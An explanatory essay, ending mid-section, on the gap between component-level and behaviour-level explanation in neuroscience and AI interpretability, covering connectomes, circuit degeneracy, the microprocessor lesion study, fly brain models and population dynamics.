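# Explaining the level between components and behaviour in brains and in AI models

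## What does a mesoscale explanation explain?

Neuroscience studies how brains produce behaviour. Interpretability research studies how an artificial neural network, such as the language model behind a chatbot, produces its outputs. Researchers in both fields can describe behaviour and can examine small parts of the system. A neuroscientist can record from one cell, and an interpretability researcher can look up any number inside a model. But they often cannot explain how the parts work together to produce the behaviour. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) call this a "joint grand challenge" for the two fields. The term "mesoscale gap" describes this problem (*meso* comes from the Greek for "middle") and is not the name of an established theory.

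### Neurons, spikes and activations

A biological neuron is a cell that sends signals to other cells. Santiago Ramón y Cajal established that neurons are separate units that communicate through contacts, and Charles Sherrington named the contacts synapses, as *Grand challenges for systems neuroscience* recounts. Most neurons signal with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses that happen either in full or not at all. Spikes from the same cell look much alike, so researchers mostly count them. A neuron's firing rate is its number of spikes per second. Some synapses make the receiving cell more likely to fire and others make it less likely, and synapses vary in strength.

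An artificial neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero or close to it. The result is the neuron's activation. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of these results at one layer, which is a set of neurons that work at the same stage. Training adjusts the weights little by little to improve the network's outputs. After that the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Very roughly, weights correspond to synapses and activations to firing rates.

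Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, or vector, for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) lays out the simple arithmetic behind this reading and writing. An embedding first turns each token into a starting vector. The vectors then pass through a series of blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, whose artificial neurons work on each position separately. Each layer computes something from weighted combinations of the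 numbers in the stream and adds the result back, so the residual stream at any depth is the starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. A last matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to choose the next token.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no "privileged basis". If someone rotated the stream's coordinates and adjusted every matrix that interacts with it to match, the model would behave the same. Unlike a brain cell, which is a physical object with a boundary, a single number in the stream depends on the choice of coordinates, so anyone who wants to know what the stream contains has to look at combinations of numbers from the start.

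### Three scales, and two uses of "mesoscale"

The microscale is the level of single components, meaning cells and synapses in a brain, or neurons and weights in a model. The macroscale is the level of the whole system and its behaviour, though neuroscientists also use the word for whole brain regions and the pathways between them. The mesoscale lies between these two levels. For the cerebral cortex, *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* gives rough sizes of micrometres for neurons and synapses, hundreds of micrometres for local circuits and columns of cells, and millimetres for regions and pathways.

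Neuroscientists use "mesoscale" in two ways that are easily confused. Anatomists use it to describe wiring. *A Proposal for a Coordinated Effort*, a 2009 plan for mapping the connections of whole animal brains, treats neighbouring neurons of a similar kind as one unit and follows the fibres that the group sends over long distances. This choice was partly practical, because nobody could then map every synapse in a complex vertebrate brain. Another reason was that no two brains match synapse for synapse, while groups of cells and their long-range connections recur much more reliably across individuals, so a finding about groups is more likely to hold for the species.

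Physiologists use "mesoscale" to describe activity, meaning what a population of neurons does from moment to moment while an animal performs a task. In *Response inhibition in premotor cortex corresponds to a complex reshuffle*, mesoscale units are populations of no fixed size, between the single cell and the brain area. A wiring map shows which groups of neurons can influence which others, but not what they do on a given occasion. A recording of activity does not necessarily show which groups are connected.

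Simulations of individual neurons and synapses have too many parameters for researchers to fit to one patient, according to *Precision non-invasive brain stimulation*, so modellers use mesoscale models, which replace each population of cells with a node that has simplified dynamics. The simplification has to respect how the cells are organised. *Between neurons and networks* relays a warning that averaging microscale detail straight up to the scale of regions can produce errors because it skips the circuits in between.

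Lengths in micrometres don't apply inside a language model, so the mesoscale there refers to groupings such as populations of units, circuits, and representations that many components share. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) borrows the neuroscientists' term for models that handle images and text. It graphs which units in a layer tend to be active together and studies the shape of that graph. The paper acknowledges that these graphs are not wiring diagrams. They fit the activity sense of "mesoscale", as does most of what interpretability has taken from neuroscience.

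### The size of the parts and the kind of question

Scale refers to the size of the parts. Biologists speak of levels of organisation, in which things at one level make up the things at the next, as molecules make up cells and cells make up tissues. The neuroscientist David Marr used levels to separate kinds of questions. Researchers who follow Marr usually distinguish three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, what procedure and representations it uses, and what physical material carries out the procedure.

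He, Achterberg and colleagues use a supermarket cash register to illustrate the three levels. The register computes addition. Its procedure depends on how it represents numbers. With decimal digits, it can add the least significant digits first and carry whenever a sum passes nine, while binary or Roman numerals would need other steps. The register can be made of gears or silicon. An answer at one level leaves the others partly open. For example, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a system that chooses the option with the highest expected value. It could calculate every expected value, sample a few possible outcomes and average them, or use a rule of thumb that usually picks the same option. The three levels simplify an earlier scheme. Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* had four, with an extra level between algorithm and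 hardware for the mechanisms that implement the algorithm.

The mesoscale is different from Marr's question about procedure, though people confuse them because each comes in the middle of a list. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) calls physical scale and Marr's levels "orthogonal", meaning that a position on one doesn't determine the position on the other. We can ask what a single cell or an entire brain region computes, by what procedure, and with which physical parts, such as ion channels.

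*Multiscale Modeling in Neuroethology* (Bursten and Dhein, 2023) describes a long dispute over how ants and honeybees find their way home. One camp holds that the insect combines its memories into a map, locates itself on it and then decides where to go. The other camp, which holds the "toolkit" view, thinks there is no map and that the brain pools commands from several separate routines, such as matching remembered landmarks or keeping a running tally of distance and direction. The camps disagree about what lies between the neurons and the routes the insects take. They share their models of the insect neuron, largely agree on which brain structures are responsible for navigation, and rarely challenge each other's records of the routes.

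More data about cells and behaviour has not settled whether insects navigate with a map or a toolkit of routines, because two accounts can fit the same data and still differ over the mechanism. Researchers who favour the map tracked bees by radar and presented their shortcuts as evidence for it. Researchers who favour the toolkit then built a simulated navigator without a map, and it followed the same paths. Experiments that give insects conflicting cues have been more informative. When landmarks contradicted ants' own running tally of distance and direction, the ants took a compromise route, and the experimenters could estimate from its angle how much each routine counted. Even so, Bursten and Dhein treat the question as open.

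### What makes an explanation mechanistic

A mechanistic explanation describes the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their organisation produces the thing to be explained. *On the nature of explanations offered by network science* (Bassett and Bertolero, 2019) gives the example of a dirt bike. Combustion in the engine turns the crankshaft, which turns the front sprocket. A chain carries the force to the rear sprocket, which transmits it through the wheel to the ground. Someone who knows this can also diagnose a fault. If the front sprocket spins and the rear one does not, the chain has probably broken.

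The same bike shows how an experiment can mislead. If the chain breaks, the rear wheel stops, even though the chain only transmits force and doesn't generate it. Likewise, if an animal loses an ability after damage to a brain region, the ability depended on that region, but the region may only supply input to the one that produces the ability. Bassett and Bertolero complain that neuroscientists often say "causes" when they have shown only "is necessary for". They want several kinds of evidence for one explicit model. Their example is the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres between two language areas. Damage to it impairs word learning, and people with a more robust bundle learn language better. These findings are consistent with the idea that the bundle carries information during word learning, but don't prove it. Vilas and colleagues make a similar complaint about interpretability research,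 where many studies find a component that affects a model's behaviour but don't specify how the component works.

This definition does not mention size. The chain explains how force reaches the rear wheel whether or not anyone describes its links. Bassett and Bertolero, who work mostly on whole brain regions and so have a stake in the answer, conclude that no scale is privileged, but the view is also common among philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Levels of Organization in Biology* (2018) gives the standard example of nested mechanisms. A receptor molecule is a working part of the process that strengthens a synapse, that process is part of how the hippocampus maps a place, and the map is part of how a mouse gets through a maze. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) apply the point to AI models and argue against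 looking for one true way to divide a network into parts. The right division depends on the researcher's aim, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception.

A mesoscale explanation describes how organised groups of components produce a behaviour, taking the inner workings of each component for granted. This is legitimate, but the explanation must still specify the groups, their operations and their organisation. A pattern in a recording does not by itself specify any of these.

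### Two neurons

A made-up case shows how far a pattern can go. An animal sees a stimulus on the right (s = +1) or on the left (s = −1), while it is running (m = +1) or standing still (m = −1). Two neurons fire at these rates, in spikes per second:

A = 10 + 3s + 2m

B = 10 − 3s + 2m

| Stimulus s | Movement m | A | B | A − B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 24 |
| +1 | −1 | 11 | 5 | 6 | 16 |
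| −1 | +1 | 9 | 15 | −6 | 24 |
| −1 | −1 | 5 | 11 | −6 | 16 |

Each neuron responds to both variables. In this simplified example, someone who already knew the formula could work out s and m from neuron A alone, because its four rates all differ. But real firing varies from trial to trial, and a rate of 11 is easily mistaken for 9, which corresponds to the opposite stimulus and the opposite movement. If s and m could take any value, A's rate would not be enough to work them out even without noise, because s = 1 with m = 0 gives a rate of 13, and so does s = 0 with m = 1.5.

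Together, A and B remove the ambiguity. Their difference, A − B = 6s, depends only on the stimulus, and their sum, A + B = 20 + 4m, depends only on movement. Each is a **direction**, a weighted combination of units' activity that stands for one variable. The weights on A and B are +1 and −1 for the stimulus, and +1 and +1 for movement. On a graph of A against B, changing the stimulus moves the point representing their activity along one diagonal, and changing movement moves it along the other, at right angles to the first. Directions in a language model involve hundreds or thousands of numbers and need not be at right angles. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by letting directions overlap. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate these directions.

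An experimenter would not have the formulas. She would record both neurons over many trials, label each trial with its stimulus, and fit weights that predict the label from the recordings. The result is a **probe**, a simple classifier that reads a variable from activations. Here it would be something like "right if A − B is above zero". Brain imaging used this method before AI research did. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, which reads a variable from the joint pattern across many small volumes of brain tissue.

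**Steering** means adding or subtracting a direction to change what a system does. When the animal is running with the stimulus on the left, A = 9 and B = 15. Adding 6 to A and subtracting 6 from B gives the pair the rates for a stimulus on the right, 15 and 9. Their sum is still 24, so the movement signal has not changed.

**Ablation** means removing something to see what changes; in a brain, the equivalent is a lesion or the silencing of cells. The result depends heavily on what one removes. If neuron A is set to zero, A − B is negative in all four cases and A + B never gets above 15, so a probe fitted to the intact pair would output "left" and "still" every time. An observer might conclude that A is the neuron for both variables, or for neither. If both neurons are instead set to their average, which removes the stimulus direction, each fires at 10 + 2m, so the stimulus information is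 lost but the movement information remains.

The sums don't show how the animal's brain worked out s and m, or that any other cell uses the difference A − B. If the only downstream neuron receives A and B with equal weights, it responds to movement but not to the stimulus. Steering along the stimulus direction then has no effect on that neuron, even though a probe reads the stimulus perfectly. Further tests are needed to distinguish information that a system uses from information that is merely present.

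Real cortex looks more like this pair than like a set of specialists. In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues analysed more than 14,000 recorded units across 43 regions of the mouse cortex. According to the Columbia Zuckerman Institute's *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, neurons in primary sensory areas were specialised, but most of the others mixed several variables, which were hard to decode from any one cell. Single units can still matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) compares a finding from prefrontal cortex, where task variables can be read from the population even after researchers exclude the selective neurons, with work on artificial networks, where changing individual, interpretable units did change behaviour. It recommends treating the choice of unit as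 a hypothesis and testing it.

Neither field can yet fully explain behaviour from such findings. More than a century after Cajal, mapping the brain's wiring in enough detail to explain its function remains a challenge, according to *Grand challenges for systems neuroscience*. *Understanding Large Language Models* finds that current explanations typically cover only a narrow set of a model's capabilities, prompts or neurons. Neuroscientists can record which cells fire and trace many of their connections, and researchers studying language models can read every weight and activation and identify some features and circuits. In both fields, researchers usually cannot show how these produce what the animal does, or what the model does across the range of prompts people give it.

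## Why do cells and wiring not yet explain behaviour in brains?

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long, and the adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a diagram of the connections between them, known as a connectome, which they traced from electron-microscope images of thin slices of worm. Biologists have since sequenced the worm's genome and catalogued its cell types. If lists of cells and connections were enough to explain behaviour, they should have explained it in this animal first. But three decades after the diagram appeared, Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, described the understanding of how the worm's structure produces its behaviour as "frustratingly incomplete".

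### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Researchers can count the synapses in a connectome, but they often cannot tell how strong a connection is, or even whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell. Many neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory chemicals. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the worm. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with the chemical glutamate, but its overall effect is to excite AIY, because it also signals with small proteins called neuropeptides.

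Connections also change while the wiring diagram stays the same. Experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others, a process called plasticity. In neuromodulation, chemicals such as serotonin or neuropeptides alter how readily cells fire and how strongly synapses act. One diagram therefore contains many possible circuits, and the animal's history and chemical state determine which one is in effect.

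Some signals bypass synapses. A neuron can release neuropeptides into the surrounding fluid, where they drift to any cell with the right receptor. Tracing the contacts between cells does not reveal this route.

Randi and colleagues measured how signals spread between neurons. They engineered worms so that light could activate any neuron and active neurons glowed more brightly. In 113 worms, they stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds and watched the other neurons in the head. This gave them data on 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 6% of the pairs met their strict standard for a functional connection. Many pairs with direct synapses met an equally strict standard for having no functional connection.

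A signal can reach a neuron by many indirect routes, so the researchers simulated the whole network instead of testing predictions from synapse counts alone. They took connection strengths from the connectome and signs from gene expression. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but overall agreement was poor. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average response for every pair, the simulation scored below 0. The researchers then fitted the signs and strengths to the measurements, using only connections in the wiring diagram. Agreement improved but was still poor, so unknown signs and strengths were probably not the whole problem.

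Signalling outside synapses explained part of the remaining mismatch between the anatomical prediction and the measurements. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release neuropeptides outside synapses, and the measurements came somewhat closer to the prediction. The clearest case was the neuron RID, which has few and weak outgoing synapses. In normal worms, stimulating RID strongly activated three types of neuron that the simulation had predicted would not respond. In the mutants, those responses shrank or disappeared.

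Errors in the simulation's assumptions about timing and cell properties could account for some of the mismatch. The RID result does not depend on these assumptions, and neither do the pairs with synapses but no measurable signal. A more serious limit is that the worms were immobilised, and came from a strain that moves sluggishly even when free. The atlas predicts better than the connectome which neurons tend to be active together in a resting worm, but it doesn't explain how a worm crawls or turns. Modellers have only partly taken the atlas into account. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026), which uses a simulation to relate groups of neurons to particular behaviours, still leaves out signals that travel outside synapses.

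### Different circuits with the same output

Even complete measurements of one animal might not carry over to the next, because different circuits can produce the same output. Biologists call this degeneracy. *Brain’s Best Kept Secret* gives the genetic code as the classic example, in which several triplets of DNA letters can stand for the same amino acid.

The best-known demonstration in neuroscience concerns the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Three groups of its neurons repeatedly fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order, a pattern called the pyloric rhythm. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a simplified model with one cell for each group and seven synapses between them. They used five versions each of two cells and six versions of the third, giving 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 combinations of cells. Four synapses could take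 five strengths each and the other three could take six each, giving 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000 combinations of synapse strengths. They simulated every cell combination with every synapse combination, 20,250,000 circuits in all.

About a fifth of the circuits, 4,047,375, produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and her colleagues then applied a stricter test. They used recordings of 99 lobsters to find the normal range of 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. On all 15 features, 452,516 circuits fell within the normal range. These circuits included all 150 combinations of cells. In one pair of circuits with nearly identical rhythms, all the synapse strengths and cell properties the researchers compared differed by a factor of at least three.

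Those 452,516 working circuits are only 2.2% of the total. One synapse had to be weak in nearly all of them, and it is also weak in the living animal. The strength of any other synapse is by itself a poor guide to whether a circuit works, because what matters is how it combines with the rest. Some simulated circuits had identical synapses but produced very different rhythms because their cells had different properties. A wiring diagram, even one marked with every synapse's strength, would not have been enough to predict which rhythm each would produce.

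These were simulations, and a range of settings that works in a model need not be one that real animals use. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a large database of models can settle how animals build their circuits at all. *Brain’s Best Kept Secret* reports that recordings have since confirmed the point, with animals producing the same rhythm from differing components. Newer models also show the effect. In one set of simulated pyloric circuits with closely matched timing, seven of the 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of the values allowed, according to *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*

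Because different circuits can produce similar output (degeneracy), averaging measurements across animals is risky. The average of several working circuits may not itself work. Disturbing the circuits can sometimes expose their differences. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into a network that produces a rhythm. The resulting shift in timing can reveal how strongly particular neurons are connected, even in circuits that looked identical beforehand.

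### A chip that engineers already understood

Neuroscientists often assume that more data will close the gap between components and behaviour. This is hard to check on a brain because nobody knows the correct explanation of how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a microprocessor, whose design is known.

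Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's early games console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections accurately enough to run old games in simulation. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each as it started up, with nobody playing.

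Students of electrical engineering learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. To add two numbers, it sends them from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their analyses would produce anything like this description.

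To imitate lesion studies, they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still reached its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors made every game fail. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. No transistor is specialised for a game. Each belongs to a simple component, such as an adder, and a game fails if its start-up code happens to need that component. But a similar result in a brain could easily lead researchers to claim that some cells are specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

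Jonas and Kording next measured tuning, which is how a cell's firing rate varies with some property of the world. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, much as cells in the visual system are. They knew from the chip's design that the five transistors they displayed have no direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the transistors' activity and the picture changed from one stage of the game to the next.

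The other analyses also gave results that looked like findings about brains:

- An algorithm sorted part of the wiring diagram into several types of transistor, although the chip has only one physical type. The groups did partly match roles in the circuit.
- Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, while larger groups were strongly coordinated, a pattern that neuroscientists also see in neurons.
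- Activity averaged over regions of the chip contained rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation.
- A test of whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's found some real influences. In *Pitfall* it missed the influence of the accumulator, which stores results, on the registers.
- A method that summarises all the transistors' activity with a few signals found ones that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the design, but knowing about them does not explain how the chip processes an instruction.

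The analyses missed the chip's design partly because the experimenters ran games on it. Even the start of a game uses many components at once, so a lesion or a correlation mixes their effects. The experimenters also looked for statistical patterns in the activity, whereas an adder is defined by the operation it performs. Jonas and Kording thought they would have done better if they had controlled the code the chip was running, for example by making it repeat a single sum. Knowing that processors contain adders would also have helped, because then they could have looked for one.

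A chip is not much like a brain, so a method could fail on the chip and still succeed on a brain, especially if brain regions specialise in particular variables. A small team designed the chip, its transistors are all alike, and it does the same thing every time, whereas neurons come in hundreds of types, fire noisily, and typically have far more inputs than a transistor does. Brains can also compensate for damage. Jonas and Kording accept the need for caution in generalising from one to the other, but they argue that most of the differences should make the chip the easier case, because it is smaller and simpler and they had perfect data. They see little reason to expect the same methods to be more informative on something more complicated.

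That reply doesn't prove that the methods fail on brains, but the study shows that tuned cells, lesions with selective effects and regional rhythms can all appear in a system where they are a poor guide to how it works. A neuroscientist who finds them in a brain therefore needs further evidence before treating them as an explanation.

### Studying behaviour before mechanism

Krakauer and colleagues argue that Jonas and Kording barely studied the chip's behaviour, because ten seconds of a game starting up with no player is only a fragment of what the machine does. An engineer who wanted to copy the console would first study how the games play, including how objects move and how the picture responds to the joystick. She could then ask what the chip must do to produce this behaviour and look for the parts that do it.

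Krakauer and colleagues argue that neuroscientists should usually begin by using carefully designed tasks to break a behaviour down into the steps an animal must carry out, and only then look for the neurons that carry them out. An experiment that switches cells on or off can show that a circuit is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues complain that researchers then restate this result with a verb such as "underlies" or "mediates", as if the verb added an explanation.

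Krakauer and colleagues' best example is the barn owl, which can find prey in the dark by sound. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed a way for a brain to use this difference. Fibres from the two ears carry signals in opposite directions along a row of cells, so each signal reaches some cells later than others. Each cell responds only when both signals arrive together. If the sound comes from the left, the left ear's signal sets off first, so the two signals meet at a cell that the left ear's signal takes longer to reach. Which cell responds therefore indicates the direction of the sound. Physiologists later looked for such fibres and cells in the owl and largely confirmed the scheme. Krakauer and colleagues doubt that anyone would have recognised it from recordings and anatomy alone.

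Their example of what happens without this preparation is mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Many researchers concluded that these cells let the monkey understand the other's intention, but the experiments included no separate behavioural test of whether the monkey understood anything.

Comparing the owl with the gerbil also shows the limits of studying behaviour. Both locate sounds from the same kind of cue, but their brains use different procedures, which researchers discovered only through physiological work. Behavioural experiments also haven't settled whether insects navigate with a map. Krakauer and colleagues allow for such limits. They claim only that behavioural work should come first in most cases, and they want findings about neurons to feed back into theories of behaviour. They also doubt that recording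 many neurons instead of one will help much without a theory that connects the recordings to behaviour, which challenges the population analyses that many neuroscientists now favour.

### What connectomes can predict

The strongest evidence that wiring can explain a great deal comes from the fruit fly. A ring of neurons near the centre of the fly's brain works like a compass. One patch of the ring is active at a time, and it moves around the ring as the fly turns. Theorists had proposed such a circuit for the sense of direction in mammals well before anyone recorded it in flies. In their models, cells near each other on the ring support each other's activity and suppress cells further away, which holds the patch together. Anatomists later found connections in the fly that fit these models, and a simple simulation has reproduced the ring's activity. But the fly learns through plasticity which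 landmark corresponds to which position on the ring, so wiring alone does not determine this. Randi and colleagues cite the compass as a case in which anatomy does not determine the working connections.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, all based on the connectome. They did not know how strong each kind of synapse was or how quickly each type of cell reacted, but by assuming that cells of the same type share these properties, they reduced the unknowns to 734 numbers. They set these by training the network to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies.

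They trained 50 copies of the network from different starting points and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether a cell prefers light or dark for all 32 cell types whose preference was already known. They also identified the two families of cells that detect the direction of motion. Both the wiring and the task were necessary. Networks predicted direction poorly when they had the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, or when they were trained on the task with only a rough wiring diagram.

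The 50 networks also showed degeneracy. For one type of cell that responds to upward motion in real flies, some networks predicted a preference for upward motion, some for downward motion and some no preference. The networks that predicted this correctly were slightly better at the task on average, and a single measurement from a real fly would rule out the others. The result supports Krakauer and colleagues in one respect, because the researchers had to know what the circuit was for. But the network predicts cell activity during one visual task, not what a fly does when it sees something move.

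Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, came closer to behaviour without training their model. They simulated about 127,000 neurons, nearly the whole central brain. In the simulation, a neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts. Each spike from another neuron raises or lowers it in proportion to the number of synapses between the two, and the voltage drifts back to rest when the spikes stop. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. A separate algorithm had predicted from images of each neuron whether it excites or inhibits others. The model had only one adjustable number, the effect of a single synapse.

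When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the model made the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fire every time. After the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, this happened in only one of 100 simulations. They then activated 106 types of neuron one by one, in the model and in live flies. The model predicted that activating 11 of these types would lift the proboscis, and 10 of them did so in live flies. Four of the 95 types that the model predicted would have no such effect also lifted it.

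The model was correct on 91% of the 164 predictions that researchers could test. That figure overstates the model's accuracy, because most cell types in the 106-type experiment have no effect on the proboscis, and always predicting "no" would have been right 87% of the time there. Outside that experiment, the model was still right on 84% of its predictions, and some of those predictions were surprising. For example, it predicted that a class of taste neurons previously linked to attraction to low salt would inhibit feeding on weak sugar but not fully block it on strong sugar, and live flies behaved that way.

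The model also did well on the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to the same cell in this circuit, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 synapses would strongly activate the cell, and recordings confirmed this, although we might expect both groups to activate it from the synapse counts alone. This may be because the other group also seems to excite neurons that inhibit the cell, but the researchers have not yet tested this explanation in flies.

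The fly model fails where the worm's wiring diagram also has gaps. It got one cell type, Usnea, wrong, probably because Usnea signals with neuropeptides. It also handles some inhibitory neurons badly, because every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibitory neurons have no activity to suppress. Shiu and colleagues don't expect it to predict exact firing rates or timing. The model doesn't include hunger or other internal states, so it can trace the path from sugar to proboscis but cannot predict whether a fly that has just eaten will extend its proboscis.

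The fly results and the worm atlas may seem to conflict because they come from very different tests. Randi and colleagues compared the size of responses across thousands of pairs of neurons. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked yes-or-no questions about two short, already well-studied pathways from the senses to movement. Neuropeptides may also matter more in the worm because they do not have far to drift in its small body.

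Others have used the fly connectome to produce hypotheses that still need testing. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) argued from connections alone that six types of cell help the fly to see shapes. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* predicts that much of the brain's activity takes place in small, nearly independent circuits, and says that testing this will require stimulating neurons. *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture* (Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) maps the connections through which a touch on the fly's head leads it to clean that spot.

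Researchers are much further from this in mammals. In 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, along with recordings of neurons in the same tissue. This lets researchers compare connections with responses cell by cell. But the tissue is too small to include the whole path from eye to muscle, so researchers cannot use it to trace a complete behaviour the way Shiu and colleagues did. The project also produced a model that predicts how neurons in mouse visual cortex respond to new kinds of images. As Allier, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Graph neural networks uncover structure and functions*, the project trained this model on the activity of 135,000 neurons without any information about their connections. The model predicts responses well but does not explain how the wiring produces them.

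Allier and colleagues are working on the opposite problem, inferring connections from activity. In simulations with up to 8,000 neurons, their method recovered connection strengths almost perfectly. The method could eventually supply the signs and strengths that microscope images lack. But the simulations did not include delays or drifting chemicals, and in a real brain researchers observe activity only indirectly.

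None of these models yet produces the behaviour of a freely moving animal. In the fly simulations, researchers choose an input and read out the response of certain neurons. A real fly's movements change what it senses next, and its muscles and joints send signals back to the brain. Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*, argue that researchers cannot predict behaviour that arises from this feedback by studying any part of the nervous system in isolation. They want models that control a simulated body in a simulated environment, and propose judging those models on whether they behave like the animal as well as how closely they match recordings.

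## What do population analyses of the brain explain?

A population analysis describes the joint activity of many neurons instead of each neuron alone. It does not require a wiring diagram, and it can use cells whose individual responses are hard to interpret. Krakauer and colleagues wanted a theory to connect such recordings to behaviour. In many population studies, the theory comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how a system's state changes over time.

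### From recordings to a path

Researchers record many neurons while an animal repeats a task, and estimate each neuron's firing rate at every moment. The rates at one moment form a list called the activity vector, with one number per neuron. With 100 neurons, this vector is a point in a space with 100 axes, and the point moves along a path as the rates change.

Neurons tend to vary together, so the points do not spread evenly through this space. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the points spread most. The first component is the direction with the most variance, the second is the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining variance, and so on. For the made-up neurons A and B from earlier, the first component is the stimulus direction, with 69% of the variance, and the second is the movement direction, with the other 31%. But PCA uses no labels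 and ranks directions only by variance, so a small signal that matters for behaviour can be among the components that researchers discard.

A few components often capture much of the variance in a population's activity. A neural manifold is the low-dimensional surface, flat or curved, on which that activity mostly stays. Musacchio (2025), in *Shared dynamics, diverse responses*, describes a ring in visual cortex, where each neuron responds most to edges at one angle and less to edges at nearby angles. An edge looks the same after turning 180 degrees, so the population's activity traces a closed loop as the edge turns. This ring follows from the tuning of single neurons, whether or not they influence each other, so a manifold is not by itself evidence of a population-level mechanism.

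To describe how activity moves, researchers use the equation

dx/dt = f(x, u)

Here x is the activity vector, often reduced to a few components, dx/dt is how fast it is changing, and u is the input from outside the population. The function f determines dx/dt from x and u. Researchers have to estimate f from data, often without measuring u.

A fixed point is a state that does not change without new input. It is an attractor if activity returns to it after a small disturbance. Suppose the state is a single number x and the input is u. If dx/dt = −x + u, x decays to zero when the input stops, so the system keeps no lasting record of the input. If dx/dt = u, x stays where it is when the input stops, so the system keeps a running total. In a space with more dimensions, a line of fixed points can store such a total. Researchers call it a line attractor if activity pushed off the line returns to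 it.

### Rotations in motor cortex

Researchers long tried to work out which feature of a movement, such as the direction or speed of the hand, each neuron in motor cortex represents. They disagreed, partly because a neuron's preferred direction while a monkey prepares a reach poorly predicts its preferred direction during the reach. In *Neural population dynamics during reaching* (2012), Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues proposed that the neurons are parts of a system that generates movement, and that much of their apparent tuning to such features is a side effect.

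They analysed 469 single neurons from four monkeys, along with 364 further recordings from implanted electrode arrays. The monkeys reached for targets on a screen after a delay, and two of them also made curved reaches around barriers. The researchers averaged each neuron's activity over repeats of the same reach and kept the six largest principal components. Within these they searched for the plane in which activity rotated most. Pure rotation in a plane follows the rule

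dx₁/dt = −ωx₂

dx₂/dt = ωx₁

where ω sets the speed of rotation. Each number drives the other, but with opposite signs, so the point goes round in a circle.

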